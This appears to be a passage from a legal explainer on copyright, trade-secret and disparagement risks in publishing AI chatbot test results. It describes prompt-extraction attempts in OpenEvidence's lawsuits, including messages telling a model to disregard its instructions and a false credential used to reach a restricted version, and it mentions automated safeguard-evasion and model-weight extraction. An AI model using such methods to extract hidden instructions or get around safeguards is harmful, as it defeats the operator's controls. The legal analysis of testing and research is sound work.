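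The volunteer owns the copyright in her account if it has a little originality, and 400 words about a family's experience almost certainly do. Typing it into the chatbot doesn't give the researcher permission to publish it. The chatbot's terms may license her words to the company, but that licence wouldn't extend to the researcher. Her copyright also covers what remains of her account in the last reply. The Copyright Office's view is that authors keep the copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in an AI output.

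The researcher should therefore get the volunteer's written permission to publish both her messages and the replies. WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, offered users free access to the chatbot in exchange for their consent to collect and share the conversations. Permission can also address privacy, which is the more serious problem because a mother is likely to care more about strangers reading her son's medical history than about who owns the copyright in her messages.

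### Releasing the whole collection

Most of a collection like the researcher's does not depend on fair use, because it consists of the researcher's own questions and model replies that nobody owns. Fair use matters for the rest, such as the recited book and any messages from people who have not given permission. Each owner could bring a separate claim, so a court would look at how much the researcher took from that owner's work, not at how much of the 3,000 transcripts it makes up. Two paragraphs may be an important part of a short article even if they are a tiny part of the collection.

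A researcher who publishes the book extract to show that the model memorises its training data has a strong fair use argument. The purpose is different from the book's, the extract is short, and nobody would read it in place of the book. The argument weakens if the researcher prints whole chapters when a few sentences would prove the point. The Supreme Court also cautioned in 2023 that a new purpose is "a matter of degree", so calling the work research won't excuse unlimited copying. For a volunteer's unpublished story, the researcher usually has to reproduce more of the work and has less excuse for not asking permission first.

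Later uses of the collection may matter too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not. He objected partly to Anthropic keeping them for any number of further uses. The researcher did not pirate anything, but anyone could use a public download for any purpose, including training commercial models. A court might be more willing to accept sharing the full files with researchers who agree to use them for checking the findings.

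Before releasing transcripts, a cautious researcher can search them for long matches with published books. The public version can replace each match with the book's title, the page and the number of matching words, while reviewers receive the complete text. This removes very little evidence about medical errors, but it removes more if the study is about memorisation, because readers may want to see whether the match is exact.

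The researcher might also own copyright in how the collection is selected and arranged. The Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated pictures in the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, but accepted that its author could own the selection and arrangement of pictures and text. A carefully chosen set of 200 revealing conversations might also qualify, though all 3,000 in the order the researcher sent them probably would not. An open licence should therefore cover the researcher's questions, notes and selection, and state that it excludes other people's text.

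### Transcripts as court evidence

Parties to lawsuits also argue about who must disclose transcripts. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, but generally protect materials prepared for the lawsuit, known as work product. The protection is strongest for documents that reveal what a lawyer was thinking.

The court in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* applied this rule to chatbot tests. Lawyers for the novelist Paul Tremblay and other authors asked ChatGPT about their clients' books and attached some of its summaries to their 2023 complaint as evidence that OpenAI had trained on the books. OpenAI demanded the rest of the lawyers' tests, including any that had failed to support their case. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to hand them over, but District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that part of the order in August 2024. She reasoned that the prompts the lawyers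 had written revealed their ideas about how to question ChatGPT. The authors still had to disclose the prompts and account settings behind the results in their complaint.

A magistrate judge in the same federal district took a similar approach to tests run for music publishers in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025). Law360 reported that a California magistrate judge ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. in June 2026 to give Midjourney some data about their own use of AI, but found the broader requests irrelevant or covered by work-product protection.

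Work-product protection lets lawyers keep their tests from an opponent, but it doesn't give them ownership of the tests or stop anyone else from sending the same prompts or publishing the replies. It also makes lawsuits a poor source of error rates, because lawyers choose which tests the public sees. OpenAI claimed in 2024 that the New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the outputs quoted in its copyright complaint. Whether or not that number is right, the quoted outputs don't show how often ordinary users would see the same thing.

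The medical researcher ran the tests for a publication, not a lawsuit, so probably couldn't use this protection. Even people facing legal trouble may not get it for material they create on their own. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York refused to protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, which he had created without his lawyers' direction. If the company sued the researcher, it could therefore ask for unpublished transcripts as well as the published ones.

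Courts can also order companies to disclose their users' transcripts. In the copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 20 million chat logs, an order that OpenAI tried to reverse, according to McKool Smith. The district judge upheld it in January 2026. The logs had identifying details removed and went to the opposing side under confidentiality rules, so outside safety researchers cannot use them to check how ChatGPT behaves.

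## Trade secrets in system prompts

Paraphrasing a system prompt usually avoids a copyright claim but is not a defence to a trade-secret claim, because trade-secret law protects the information as well as the wording. A researcher who reports that a medical chatbot's instructions discourage it from recommending emergency care may disclose a secret without copying any of the text. The company has to explain how the text was still secret if its own product showed it to a customer.

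The leading US lawsuits ended without a ruling on whether prompt extraction breaks trade-secret law. In 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued three competitors over how they had questioned its chatbot, and two of the suits included trade-secret claims. It dropped one suit and settled the other two.

### What the company must prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets a company sue in federal court over misappropriation of a trade secret, and most states have similar laws. To show that its prompt is a trade secret, the company must prove that the prompt is secret, that it has value because it is secret, and that the company took reasonable measures to protect it. It must also show that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it in circumstances that the Act forbids.

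A system prompt usually starts out secret. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) stated that only the handful of employees who worked on its prompt had access to it. Secrecy becomes harder to claim once a chatbot recites the prompt to a customer. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that owners lose their right in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The company can reply that it never chose to disclose anything, and that one customer's knowledge doesn't make the prompt generally known.

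That reply fails if the information is "readily ascertainable" by proper means, because the DTSA doesn't protect information of that kind. If asking is proper, a prompt that any user can get with one message is readily ascertainable, though one that takes experts weeks to extract probably isn't. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) lists this among the issues that OpenEvidence's first suit raised and left unanswered. An old leak may not make the current version readily ascertainable, because companies rewrite their prompts and may have added something new.

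The value of a system prompt depends on its contents. A competitor would gain nothing from a rule telling a chatbot to be polite, but might gain a lot from a tested procedure for checking drug interactions. OpenEvidence described its own prompt as the product of years of investment and experiment, but James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called system prompts "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model" in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

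Safety researchers often care most about a third kind of instruction, which would embarrass the company if it came out. Under the DTSA, a trade secret's value must come from keeping the information from someone who could profit by disclosing or using it. An instruction for the chatbot to play down side effects may spare the company criticism while it stays secret, but a competitor would gain little from learning it. The company would struggle to show that this line alone is a trade secret, so it would probably claim the whole prompt.

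OpenEvidence said that it encrypted its code, made staff sign confidentiality agreements, banned extraction in its terms of use, trained the model to resist it and blocked accounts that tried. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* quotes a lawyer who thought that the terms and the monitoring could help OpenEvidence show that it had protected the secret and that the access was improper. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that a ban on reverse engineering doesn't make the contents of a publicly released product hard to find out.

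A developer's secrecy measures only have to be reasonable, and nobody knows how to make a model that never leaks. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University expects that a court will eventually find that some developer took reasonable measures even though a clever user got around them. But a defendant could point to OWASP's 2025 guidance, which advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, an article from a law firm that advises companies, recommends keeping sensitive logic out of the parts of a system that users can reach. If a company could have done that cheaply and didn't, a court might reasonably doubt that it took enough care.

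### OpenEvidence against Pathway

OpenEvidence's chatbot uses recent medical literature to answer clinical questions. In early 2025, members of the public could ask it two questions a week. Health professionals got unlimited free use of a more powerful version, but had to register with a National Provider Identifier, a number the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

On 26 February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and Louis Mullie, its co-founder and chief medical officer. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had registered in September 2024 with the identifier of a real medical professional in Florida, and that on 9 November he sent dozens of messages designed to make the chatbot disclose its system prompt. Some added the request to a medical question, and others told the model to disregard its instructions. He also typed a gloating phrase from internet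 gaming that appears in many published examples of such attacks, and OpenEvidence offered this as proof of malice.

Before the lawsuit, OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter on 19 December demanding that it stop and explain what it had obtained. Pathway wrote back offering a "voluntary pause". It said the messages were benign and sent in good faith, and compared them to the benchmarking that AI companies routinely do on each other's products. According to OpenEvidence, Pathway tried to get back into the platform after receiving the letter.

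OpenEvidence made five claims, including misappropriation of trade secrets and unfair competition under Massachusetts law. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it claimed that Mullie's use of a false credential was unauthorised access and that responding had cost it more than $5,000. Its contract claim relied on terms of use that banned impersonation and attempts to get around protective measures. Under the DMCA, it alleged that the defendants had bypassed the registration check and the platform's built-in refusals. It listed the chatbot's answers among its copyrighted works, which seems to conflict with the rule that copyright requires a human author.

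It also asked the court to order the destruction of any Pathway product derived from its secrets, and to make Pathway hand over every version of its source code for inspection, along with internal messages.

The most useful part of the complaint for outside testers is OpenEvidence's concession that competitors may test a chatbot's ordinary outputs, which it compared to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe. On this view, the medical researcher's 3,000 test questions are clearly lawful. The comparison works less well for prompt extraction, because Mullie's messages went through the same chat window as everyone else's questions.

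Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had never identified its secret. It said the complaint was full of metaphors such as "crown jewel" and "blueprint" but didn't disclose the prompt's contents, even under seal, or explain how the prompt differed from those that companies such as Anthropic publish. American courts require plaintiffs to describe a secret clearly enough to separate it from what is already public. This requirement is awkward for the owner of a system prompt, who may have to admit that most of it is ordinary.

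Pathway's second argument was that it had obtained nothing. It said the whole dispute concerned one 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot answered every attempt with some variation on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." OpenEvidence's complaint quoted Mullie's messages but left out the replies. The company alleged only "on information and belief" that Pathway had acquired at least fragments of the prompt. Lawyers use that phrase for something the plaintiff suspects but can't yet prove.

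Pathway was right that a failed attempt is not misappropriation under the civil part of the Act. But a court can issue an order to prevent "threatened misappropriation", which may be why OpenEvidence repeatedly accused the defendants of obtaining its secrets or threatening to. Such an order would have barred further attempts, but OpenEvidence could not have recovered damages for secrets the defendants never obtained.

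On the false credential, Pathway Medical replied that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no American identifier and had otherwise registered under his real name and email address. It added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had posed as a doctor to try Pathway's product. It argued that OpenEvidence's website was open to the public, so there had been no hacking, and that the site's terms of use were not an enforceable contract.

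Commentators at the time treated the case as a test of whether questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law introduced the lawsuit with that question. Pathway did not make this argument in its motion. It was denying that it had obtained the prompt, so it had no need to defend how it had done so.

The court never resolved these issues. Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors and has its own AI products, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. On 23 October OpenEvidence withdrew the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The withdrawal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and the company planned to pursue them in a lawsuit it had already filed against Doximity.

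### Veracity Health and Doximity

OpenEvidence had sued both Doximity and another competitor, Veracity Health, in June 2025. It accused Veracity of asking more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation of its model. Steptoe notes that this complaint contained no trade-secret claim, and suggests this may be because any user can see how a chatbot answers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence and Veracity told the court on 31 October that they had reached a settlement and expected to agree final terms within 30 days.

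The Doximity lawsuit came closer to a ruling on system prompts. OpenEvidence again claimed the prompt as a trade secret and quoted messages asking for it. Doximity responded that the information couldn't be secret, because the defendants had looked for it by asking the chatbot, as any member of the public could. It also pointed out that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts to obtain it. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims in an amended complaint.

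OpenEvidence's contract claims survived a further motion to dismiss. The defendants later admitted that they had caused questions about a system prompt to be submitted to its platform, Steptoe reports. The dispute also grew beyond prompts. Doximity sued OpenEvidence for allegedly promoting itself with false claims, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other in spat over medical AI*. In November 2025, two of OpenEvidence's rivals told the Massachusetts court that it had used lawsuits in a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", Law360 reported. Doximity and OpenEvidence settled, Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

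OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim when someone challenged it, although the company was well funded and had chat logs and a commercial rival to blame. This doesn't prove that the claim was bad, because the company may have wanted to avoid describing its prompt to a competitor, or may have had no evidence that anyone had obtained it. A company suing a university researcher would face the same problems of proof, and it would probably put its contract claim first too.

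### Asking as reverse engineering

The DTSA permits reverse engineering and "any other lawful means of acquisition". In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as working backward from a known product. A researcher does this when they notice that a chatbot always changes the subject when asked about a certain drug, and infer that it has an instruction to do so. Getting the chatbot to recite the instruction is harder to classify, since the user doesn't work anything out. Grimmelmann told Bloomberg Law that extraction is both "a competitive sport" and a common form of reverse engineering. But two trade-secret lawyers writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025) thought it unclear whether extraction is more like taking a machine apart to see how it works, which is legal, or breaking in to steal the blueprints, which is not.

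Chambers's third comparison is to a spy film in which someone injects a victim with truth serum. But the victim has a duty to keep the secret and loses the power to do so, whereas a chatbot has no legal duties, and its owner chose to give it the document and let strangers talk to it. A manual sealed inside a machine seems a closer comparison, since someone who buys the machine may open it and read the manual.

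The company's best answer is that users don't buy or possess a hosted chatbot and only get conditional access to a service. This differs from the older cases, but it may not matter much, because the Act also permits other lawful means of acquisition. If sending the message was lawful, the user doesn't need to show that it was reverse engineering.

A ruling in X.AI's lawsuit against OpenAI may also help people who merely ask a chatbot questions. X.AI sued after several of its employees moved to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the amended complaint because asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A message written specifically to defeat a chatbot's safeguards is more pointed than an interview question, but a former employee has duties to breach, unlike a chatbot.

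### Compulife and automated questions

Companies can cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) for the principle that someone can steal a trade secret through a public website. Anyone could enter details such as age and postcode on Compulife's free site and get quotes from its database of life-insurance premiums. Competitors hired a hacker, whose program requested quotes for every possible combination of details for two postcodes. In four days it collected more than 43 million quotes, which the competitors used on their own websites.

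The trial judge found no misappropriation, partly because the quotes were available to the public. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed. It accepted that the individual quotes were not secret and that collecting them by hand would hardly ever be improper. But it said the database as a whole could still be a secret, and that using a program to collect more quotes than any human practicably could might be improper. In 2024, after a second trial, the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated Compulife's secrets.

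The court drew on *E.I. duPont deNemours v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers had flown over a half-built chemical plant to record its layout. Taking photographs from public airspace was otherwise legal, but the Fifth Circuit held that it could still be an improper means, because DuPont couldn't reasonably be expected to roof the whole site during construction. Goldman told Bloomberg Law that aerial photography was expensive then, whereas anyone can now look at satellite images. What counts as improper may similarly change as prompt extraction becomes routine.

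The court's reasoning about volume in *Compulife* doesn't apply to a researcher who extracts a prompt with a few typed messages, because a human can do that by hand. A program that tries 50,000 variations until one gets past the safeguards is much closer to the facts of *Compulife*. OpenEvidence could have argued that its case was stronger than Compulife's in one respect, because Compulife gave away its quotes one at a time, while OpenEvidence never meant to disclose any of its prompt.

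The medical researcher's 3,000 questions may also be automated, but they measure a sample of the answers that the company offers to every customer and don't reconstruct a hidden database. Sending a much larger set of questions to copy the model raises different issues.

### Broken terms and false identities

Most terms of service that forbid reverse engineering would make prompt extraction a breach of contract, if they are enforceable. Whether that breach also counts as "improper means" under trade-secret law depends on the court and the state. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a software company alleged that a competitor had downloaded a trial copy of its program, accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering, and reverse-engineered the program anyway. A federal court in California held that breaking the licence "does not convert reverse engineering into an improper means", according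 to Law Bulletin Media.

Texas's trade-secret statute helps companies more because it treats reverse engineering as proper "unless prohibited". A company could argue there that a ban in its terms makes reverse engineering improper. The federal Act has no such phrase, but it does cover breaches of a duty to maintain secrecy. Under that Act, a company would have a stronger claim if its terms made users promise to keep the chatbot's instructions confidential than if they only banned reverse engineering. A judge might still hesitate to find a serious duty of secrecy in terms that millions of people accepted without reading.

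The California rule makes better sense for public products. Adding a line to its terms shouldn't give a company a claim against people who never agreed to them, and the company can still sue the person who broke the contract.

Lying about who you are is legally riskier, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. Bloomberg Law reported that the allegedly stolen credentials might have satisfied this part of OpenEvidence's claim, even if courts doubted that asking a chatbot for its secrets was improper in itself. In *Compulife*, too, one of the defendants allegedly obtained the company's software by letting the company believe he worked with an existing customer.

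A lie about identity should count against someone only if it gained them access they would not otherwise have had. Pathway argued that the false identifier gained Mullie nothing because he could have typed the same messages on the public site. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the public could ask only two questions a week, whereas Mullie sent dozens in 15 minutes and reached a more powerful version of the system. A researcher who gives a nickname on a site that lets anyone register gains no access that their real name would have denied them.

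Medical testers often pretend to be patients during a conversation because they want to know what patients will be told. OpenEvidence listed "posing as sick patients" among the extreme measures it said the defendants had taken to get its secrets. That may be fair if the pretence is meant to extract the prompt. But a tester who only wants a medical answer doesn't obtain any secret by pretending, so the company has no trade-secret claim.

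### Researchers compared with rivals

Trade-secret law has no equivalent of fair use. A non-commercial purpose isn't a defence, and disclosing a secret is as much a violation as using it in a product. A researcher who posts a prompt online can do more harm than a competitor who steals it, because the competitor will normally keep it private. Posting it gives it to all competitors at once and may permanently destroy the secret.

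A researcher is nonetheless in a better position than a competitor in several ways. A court can award the company its actual losses and the defendant's gains, but a university laboratory gains no sales from a leaked prompt. Extra damages require wilful and malicious conduct, which is harder to show when the researcher reported the problem to the company first. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets, unlike the civil claim, covers attempts, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, an intent much more typical of a competitor than a scientist.

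If the prompt turned up in the replies to normal test questions, the researcher in the medical case has a further advantage over Mullie, because they weren't trying to get it and so used no improper means. But the Act also covers secrets learned by accident or mistake. Someone who knows, or has reason to know, that they received a trade secret this way can be liable for disclosing it, unless they had already changed their position in reliance on it. A researcher who reads "do not reveal these instructions" at the top of the text has been warned that the company regards it as confidential, although that sentence can't turn readily available information into a trade secret.

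The researcher can reduce this risk by publishing only the line that explains the medical errors and sending the full prompt to the company. That line is probably worth little to a competitor, so disclosing it is safer than disclosing the tool descriptions and worked examples around it. If the prompt suggests that the company is breaking the law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833 protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report the suspected violation, but it wouldn't protect a public post.

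### Publishing what someone else extracted

Many people who write about system prompts get the text from a public collection or from someone else, rather than extracting it themselves. The DTSA's rule against passing on improperly obtained secrets applies to them only if extraction is an improper means. Their liability would then depend partly on what they knew, and a publisher who used a file with a title like "leaked prompt" would find it hard to claim ignorance.

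A system prompt that has been posted online may no longer be secret. In 1995 a federal court in Virginia rejected a trade-secret claim against the Washington Post over Church of Scientology documents, partly because someone had already put them on the internet. The court said that the person who first posts a secret may be liable, but a person who merely downloads it is not. It also matters how long the information has been available and how widely it has spread. A prompt that has been in a popular public collection for a month is in practice known to every interested competitor, but a link shared with five people an hour ago may not have destroyed the secret.

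The First Amendment gives publishers some protection even when the information is still secret, but the Supreme Court has not decided how much. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person illegally recorded a telephone call between two teachers' union officials about pay negotiations, and a radio host played the tape. The Court held that the host was not liable, because he had taken no part in the recording and the call concerned a matter of public importance. It expressly left open whether the First Amendment would also protect disclosures of "trade secrets or domestic gossip".

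Lower courts have filled only part of the gap. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a student who ran a website about Ford published confidential company documents that others had given him. The judge found evidence that he had broken Michigan's trade-secret law, but refused to order him to stop publishing because that would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before a full trial. The ruling didn't rule out damages.

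The California Supreme Court was less protective in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had posted a program, written by someone else, that unscrambled DVDs. The court held that a ban on posting it could be constitutional if the program contained a trade secret, because the technical details had no public importance beyond their use. A lower court lifted the ban the next year because the program had spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret.

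A journalist who quotes a medical chatbot's instruction to play down risks would be in a position much closer to the radio host's than to Bunner's, because patients have an obvious interest in that instruction. Someone who posts 128 tool descriptions without comment has a weaker case, even though the whole file may be useful to other researchers. Nobody who arranged or paid for the extraction can rely on *Bartnicki*, because the radio host played no part in getting the tape.

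Companies also lack a quick way to remove trade secrets from the internet. The DMCA's takedown procedure applies only to copyright. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property claims, but Congress excluded DTSA claims from that exception. For that reason, a federal court in Massachusetts dismissed a DTSA claim against a website over an employee's anonymous reviews in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018). A company that wants a prompt taken down therefore has a reason to send a copyright notice, even when it is worried about losing a secret.

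### The EU Directive

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as American law does, but it is clearer about testing and free speech. Article 3 makes it lawful to acquire a secret through the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product. The product must either be publicly available or be lawfully held by someone with no valid legal duty to limit their acquisition of the secret.

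It is therefore arguable whether terms of service can prohibit such testing. The condition about legal duties most naturally applies only to products in someone's possession. If so, a contract couldn't remove the right to test a product on public sale. Germany's 2019 statute implementing the Directive lists the two cases separately and attaches the condition only to products in someone's possession. But the Directive's recitals describe reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". It is also uncertain whether a chatbot on a company's server is a "product or object". A company could argue that extracting the prompt is unauthorised copying of an electronic file under its control, which article 4 forbids.

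Article 5 has no close American counterpart. It requires courts to reject a claim when the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret while exercising freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media. Courts must also reject a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Unlike *Bartnicki*, Article 5 can also protect people who took part in acquiring the secret.

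A researcher who showed that a medical chatbot had instructions to hide known dangers would have a strong defence under either heading. A researcher who published an unremarkable prompt could rely only on freedom of expression, and a court would weigh the value of publication against the company's interest in secrecy. The article protects researchers only once a case reaches court, and it doesn't prevent the company from closing their account.

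In *Mars v. Teknowledge* (1999), an English case decided before the Directive existed, a company had reverse-engineered the encrypted software in Mars's coin-sorting machine. Mars argued that the encryption put anyone who opened the machine on notice that its contents were confidential. Mr Justice Jacob rejected this, holding that someone who bought a product on the open market was free to find out how it worked, and that encryption did not impose a duty of confidence on the buyer. A British researcher could argue that a system prompt that begins with an order to keep it secret likewise imposes no such duty, though Mars had sold its machines and a chatbot company sells only access.

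## Descriptions and copies of a model's behaviour

Of the three things the medical researcher published, the table of error rates is the hardest for the company to suppress because it quotes neither the system prompt nor the chatbot's replies. But someone with enough transcripts like those used to compile it could train a second chatbot to answer much as the first does. Companies and legislators object far more to such copying than to a count of mistakes, though collecting transcripts for either purpose can look the same in a company's logs.

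### Who owns an error rate

Suppose the chatbot answered 210 of the 3,000 questions wrongly, or 7%. That figure is a fact about a product, and copyright doesn't protect facts. The Supreme Court explained in *Feist*, the telephone-directory case, that the first person to report a fact has only discovered it. Section 102(b) also excludes methods from copyright, so a company that owns the copyright in its software doesn't own what the software does. Copyright therefore doesn't stop anyone from reporting that the chatbot recommends antibiotics too readily.

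The company could cite *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that a quiz book about the comedy series *Seinfeld* infringed copyright. The show's writers had made up the "facts" in the quiz. A chatbot's replies have no human writers, and nobody made up the 7%. The comparison would be closer if a novelist had written a life story for a chatbot character and someone had published a quiz about it.

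Measuring a model's error rate requires judging which answers are wrong, and copyright can protect figures that result from judgement. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protected a price guide's estimates of what collectible coins were worth. If that reasoning applied to error rates, the researcher who graded the answers would hold the copyright.

Trade-secret law is no more help to the company, because behaviour that a product shows to every customer is hard to call secret. Anyone can ask the chatbot the same questions and count the mistakes. The company's internal test results may still be secret, so a researcher who publishes a leaked spreadsheet of them takes a risk that a researcher who runs the tests independently does not.

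Nobody owns a model's error rate or a documented tendency in its behaviour. However, some terms of service restrict the publication of test results, so a researcher who agreed to them may breach a contract by publishing such findings.

### Rare behaviour, unreleased models and hidden reasoning

Some behaviour is too rare for an ordinary customer to notice. If a fault appears once in a million replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, so a tester needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance. Such a fault is not readily ascertainable, and the company could point to the *Compulife* ruling on automated collection. But Compulife's competitors had rebuilt a database that Compulife had assembled and guarded. A chatbot company may not know about the fault, and a competitor would gain little from knowing about it.

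The company has a better argument when many queries reveal how it designed the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could calculate the width of some OpenAI models from the numbers its API returned. For two older models, they also recovered an entire layer of weights for less than $20. OpenAI had agreed to the extraction, and the researchers withheld the width of a newer model at its request. This was reverse engineering, so they might have won a lawsuit even without OpenAI's agreement. But the newer model's width was a design choice that OpenAI had kept to itself, so it is a much better candidate for a trade secret than a rate of wrong answers.

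An unreleased model's behaviour can be a trade secret because the model has no customers yet. Competitors would like to know how well it writes software and when it will come out. Testers who see it early have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and someone who publishes their leaked results could be liable too. Most of the protection ends on release, when anyone can repeat the tests. If the company changes the model before release, results for the earlier version may stay secret, even if they show a danger that the company says it has fixed. Developers sometimes let the public try an unreleased model under a code name, and those users are free to describe what they saw.

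Hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Companies typically hide the full trace from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, an explainer from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Copyright offers little protection because the model wrote the trace. A trade-secret claim is stronger because the company conceals the text and competitors could train on it.

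That claim is much stronger against someone who publishes 100,000 traces than against someone who reports one finding from them. A competitor can't build anything from a report that the chatbot recommended a dose its own reasoning had identified as dangerous. How the researcher obtained the trace also matters. Using prompts to extract it raises the same unsettled question as extracting a system prompt, but that question doesn't arise for a researcher who only compares visible answers.

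### When the company says the finding is false

A company that can't claim to own a finding can still sue over its accuracy, for business disparagement. This claim, sometimes called product disparagement, covers false statements that damage a company's trade. The company generally has to prove that the statement was false, that the speaker acted with malice and that the company lost money as a result.

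Product testers have some constitutional protection. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a loudspeaker maker sued over a magazine review that said the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found this false because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. Bose still lost in the Supreme Court because it had not shown that the reviewer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. An honest mistake in a published error rate should get the same protection if the court applies the same standard.

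That protection helps a defendant much less before trial, as *X Corp. v. Media Matters* shows. In November 2023 Media Matters, a media-monitoring non-profit, reported that the social network X had shown major brands' advertisements next to antisemitic and neo-Nazi posts. Many companies then stopped advertising on X, and its owner, Elon Musk, threatened a "thermonuclear" response (Fortune, 2024). X sued in Texas for business disparagement and interference with its contracts.

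X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big brands, then refreshed the page until the advertisements it wanted appeared. According to X, Media Matters was the only user who saw some of the pairings. X did not allege that the screenshots were fake. A developer could make the same complaint about almost any red-teaming result, because red-teamers try to produce failures that ordinary users rarely see.

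Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. Law & Crime's *'Sufficient allegations'* noted that a trial was scheduled for the following April. The ruling meant only that X would have a valid claim if its allegations were true, but Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that Musk had in effect already won. A SLAPP is a lawsuit that punishes critics through the cost of defending against it. Texas has a law for dismissing such suits early, but a federal appeals court held in 2019 that it doesn't apply in federal courts.

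Later events support Techdirt's point about cost. In July 2025 an appeals court told O'Connor to reconsider whether the case belonged in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters' Texas to California Bid* (2025). In December another appeals court let X continue related lawsuits in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). On 23 April 2026, nearly two and a half years after X sued, a Texas judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026).

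The medical researcher can't prevent such a lawsuit but can make it harder for the claimant to win. "The chatbot answered 7% of our 3,000 questions wrongly" is safer than "the chatbot gets 7% of medical questions wrong", particularly if the researcher chose difficult questions. Publishing the questions and the number of attempts also helps. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals special protection unless the author acted with malice.

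### Copying a model by questioning it

In distillation, one model (the teacher) answers a large set of prompts, and another (the student) is trained to give similar answers. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A company distilling its own model can train the student on all these probabilities. After "the patient has a", for example, the teacher might put 40% on "fever" and 15% on "cough". An outsider often gets only the word the teacher produced, so the student learns less from each answer and needs many more of them.

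Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when competitors distil those models, partly because of the money involved. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, cites reports that OpenAI spent more than $2 billion developing GPT-5, while the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million on computing for its R1 model. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller one covers only the final training, but even a much smaller gap would give competitors a strong reason to copy. The Frontier Model Forum also raises the safety concern that a student model can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards.

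The property the competitor has taken is harder to identify. The outputs have no human author, and the student model doesn't contain the teacher's weights. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes a trade-secret theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned, and customers can use it only through access the owner controls. The firm thinks a court could easily extend *Compulife* to this kind of mass collection. But it found no published decision that addresses the issue, and it says the law is unsettled on whether breaking a ban on training competing models turns reverse engineering into theft.

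Competitors have a decent argument from *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida ban on using a finished boat hull as a mould for copies. The Court held that a state could not give patent-like protection to a product on public sale. The case doesn't settle the matter for AI models, because a boat builder buys the hull, whereas a chatbot customer gets only answers. Congress later protected hull designs with a federal statute and could do something similar for AI models.

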